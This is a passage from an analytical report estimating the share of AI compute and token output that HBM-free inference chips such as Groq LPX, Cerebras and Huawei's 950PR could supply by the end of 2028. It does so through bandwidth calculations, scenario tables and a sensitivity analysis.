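W is the size of the expert weights, s is the number of tokens per second for each user, and B is the GPUs' total memory bandwidth. A Rubin rack has 1,584 TB/s of bandwidth, and a trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 GB at 4 bits. The results are:

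| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | Bandwidth spent on weights without LPX | Extra output with LPX |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 400 | 13% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 46% |
| 2,000 | 63% | 170% |

At ordinary speeds, LPX therefore adds almost nothing to a Rubin rack's token output. Huang said in the keynote that Nvidia's GPU racks can't reach 1,000 tokens per second by themselves, and promised a 35-fold improvement at the most expensive tier. The multiple can be very large there because GPUs alone would produce so few tokens at that speed. The formula leaves out the delays between chips, so the real gain could be larger or smaller.

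This makes an LPX rack's fixed rating of 159 H100e misleading. If LPX racks fill a quarter of a data centre and every rack uses about the same power, there is one LPX rack for every three Rubin racks. The three Rubin racks are worth about 1,900 H100e. Adding the LPX rack frees bandwidth equivalent to about 30 H100e at 50 tokens per second, 240 H100e at 400 and 600 H100e at 1,000.

Cerebras' machines can work alone or paired with chips that use HBM. Huawei's 950PR can also do prefill for chips with HBM, which then have more time for decode.

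### Three scenarios for 2028

The scenarios below start from about 50 million H100e of HBM-based compute at the end of 2026. The low scenario combines slow growth in HBM-free chips with fast growth in HBM chips, and the high scenario does the reverse. Figures are for the end of 2028, in millions of H100e, with the assumption behind each in brackets.

| Family | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
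| Chips with HBM | 450 (3-fold growth a year) | 310 (2.5-fold) | 200 (2-fold) |
| Nvidia's graphics cards in servers | 0.7 (1.3-fold growth a year) | 1.7 (2-fold) | 3.8 (3-fold) |
| Cerebras | 0.14 (400 megawatts) | 0.35 (1,000 megawatts) | 0.7 (2,000 megawatts) |
| Groq LPX | 0.8 (15,000 wafers a year) | 3.1 (5,000 a month) | 9.0 (15,000 a month) |
| Huawei's 950PR and similar chips | 0.5 (production nearly stops) | 1.1 (output stays at the 2026 plan) | 2.7 (output doubles each year) |
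| Qualcomm, Intel and Meta chips with phone memory | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The middle figure for HBM chips is demanding but plausible. It requires the equivalent of 30 million new Rubin GPUs, which would need about 4.3 billion GB of HBM a year. TrendForce puts HBM at 9% of DRAM output, which implies a rate of about 3.6 billion GB a year at the end of 2026, and expects that share to grow.

For Cerebras, the middle figure assumes that OpenAI's 750 megawatts arrive on time and other customers add 250. Sacra's *Cerebras* reports that Morgan Stanley projects $8 billion of revenue in 2028. If OpenAI pays $20 billion for 750 megawatts over three to four years, that revenue would pay for about 900 to 1,200 megawatts for a year.

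The Groq figures assume 40 working chips per wafer and the current chip's speed. The low and high values come from conflicting reports of Samsung's production, and the middle value is half the monthly rate that Wang estimated for 2026. The figures for phone-memory chips are mostly guesswork because Qualcomm hasn't published the AI200's arithmetic rate. They count each card as 1 H100e.

The scenarios convert H100e into tokens using Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights and conversations of 8,000 tokens. Memory bandwidth and capacity limit two H100s to about 2,900 tokens per second, or 1,450 per H100e. The same calculation gives similar results for Rubin GPUs and RTX PRO cards. The scenarios use a third of the H100 figure, about 500 tokens per second per H100e, to allow for inefficiency and idle time. Four Cerebras wafers would match this rate per H100e with eight users at 2,000 tokens per second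 each.

The scenarios also assume that companies use 60% of HBM compute and 90% of stand-alone HBM-free compute for inference. LPX racks count only for the extra tokens they provide at 50 tokens per second per user.

| Result for HBM-free chips | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (million H100e) | 2.2 | 6.5 | 17 |
| Share of the world's H100e | 0.5% | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| Share without LPX | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
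| Possible output (trillion tokens a day) | 60 | 160 | 390 |
| Share of tokens | 0.5% | 1.9% | 7% |

In the middle scenario, HBM-free compute grows more than sixfold from the roughly 1 million H100e (including the 950PR) expected at the end of 2026, but its share stays at about 2%. The token figures are estimates of what the hardware could produce if it ran only this model, not forecasts of demand. Larger models or longer conversations would lower them.

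The high scenario is hard to believe as a whole. Its 9 million H100e of LPX would fill about 57,000 racks. At three Rubin racks per LPX rack, nearly three-quarters of all the HBM compute added in 2027 and 2028 would have to work with LPX. That would leave very little room for Google, Amazon and AMD, or for Nvidia customers who care mainly about throughput.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the middle scenario and changes one assumption at a time:

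| Assumption changed | Share of H100e | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HBM compute grows 3-fold or 2-fold a year | 1.4–3.1% | 1.3–2.9% |
| Groq LPX, low or high | 1.3–3.8% | 1.7–2.5% |
| Graphics cards, low or high | 1.7–2.7% | 1.4–2.8% |
| Huawei's 950PR, low or high | 1.8–2.5% | 1.6–2.6% |
| Cerebras, low or high | 2.0–2.1% | 1.8–2.0% |
| Companies use 80% or 40% of HBM compute for inference | no change | 1.4–2.8% |

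Groq production has the largest effect on the share of H100e. The share of tokens depends most on the growth of HBM compute, because LPX contributes little at ordinary speeds. Cerebras barely changes either share, even if OpenAI buys everything it has an option on.

Demand for speed could change the HBM-free share of tokens more than any of these assumptions. If the Rubin racks that work with LPX served each user at 400 tokens per second instead of 50, the same LPX racks would free eight times as much GPU bandwidth. By this calculation, the HBM-free share in the middle scenario would rise from 1.9% to about 4%. At 1,000 tokens per second or more, SRAM machines might produce a large share of all tokens, but no company publishes how many tokens it sells at that speed.
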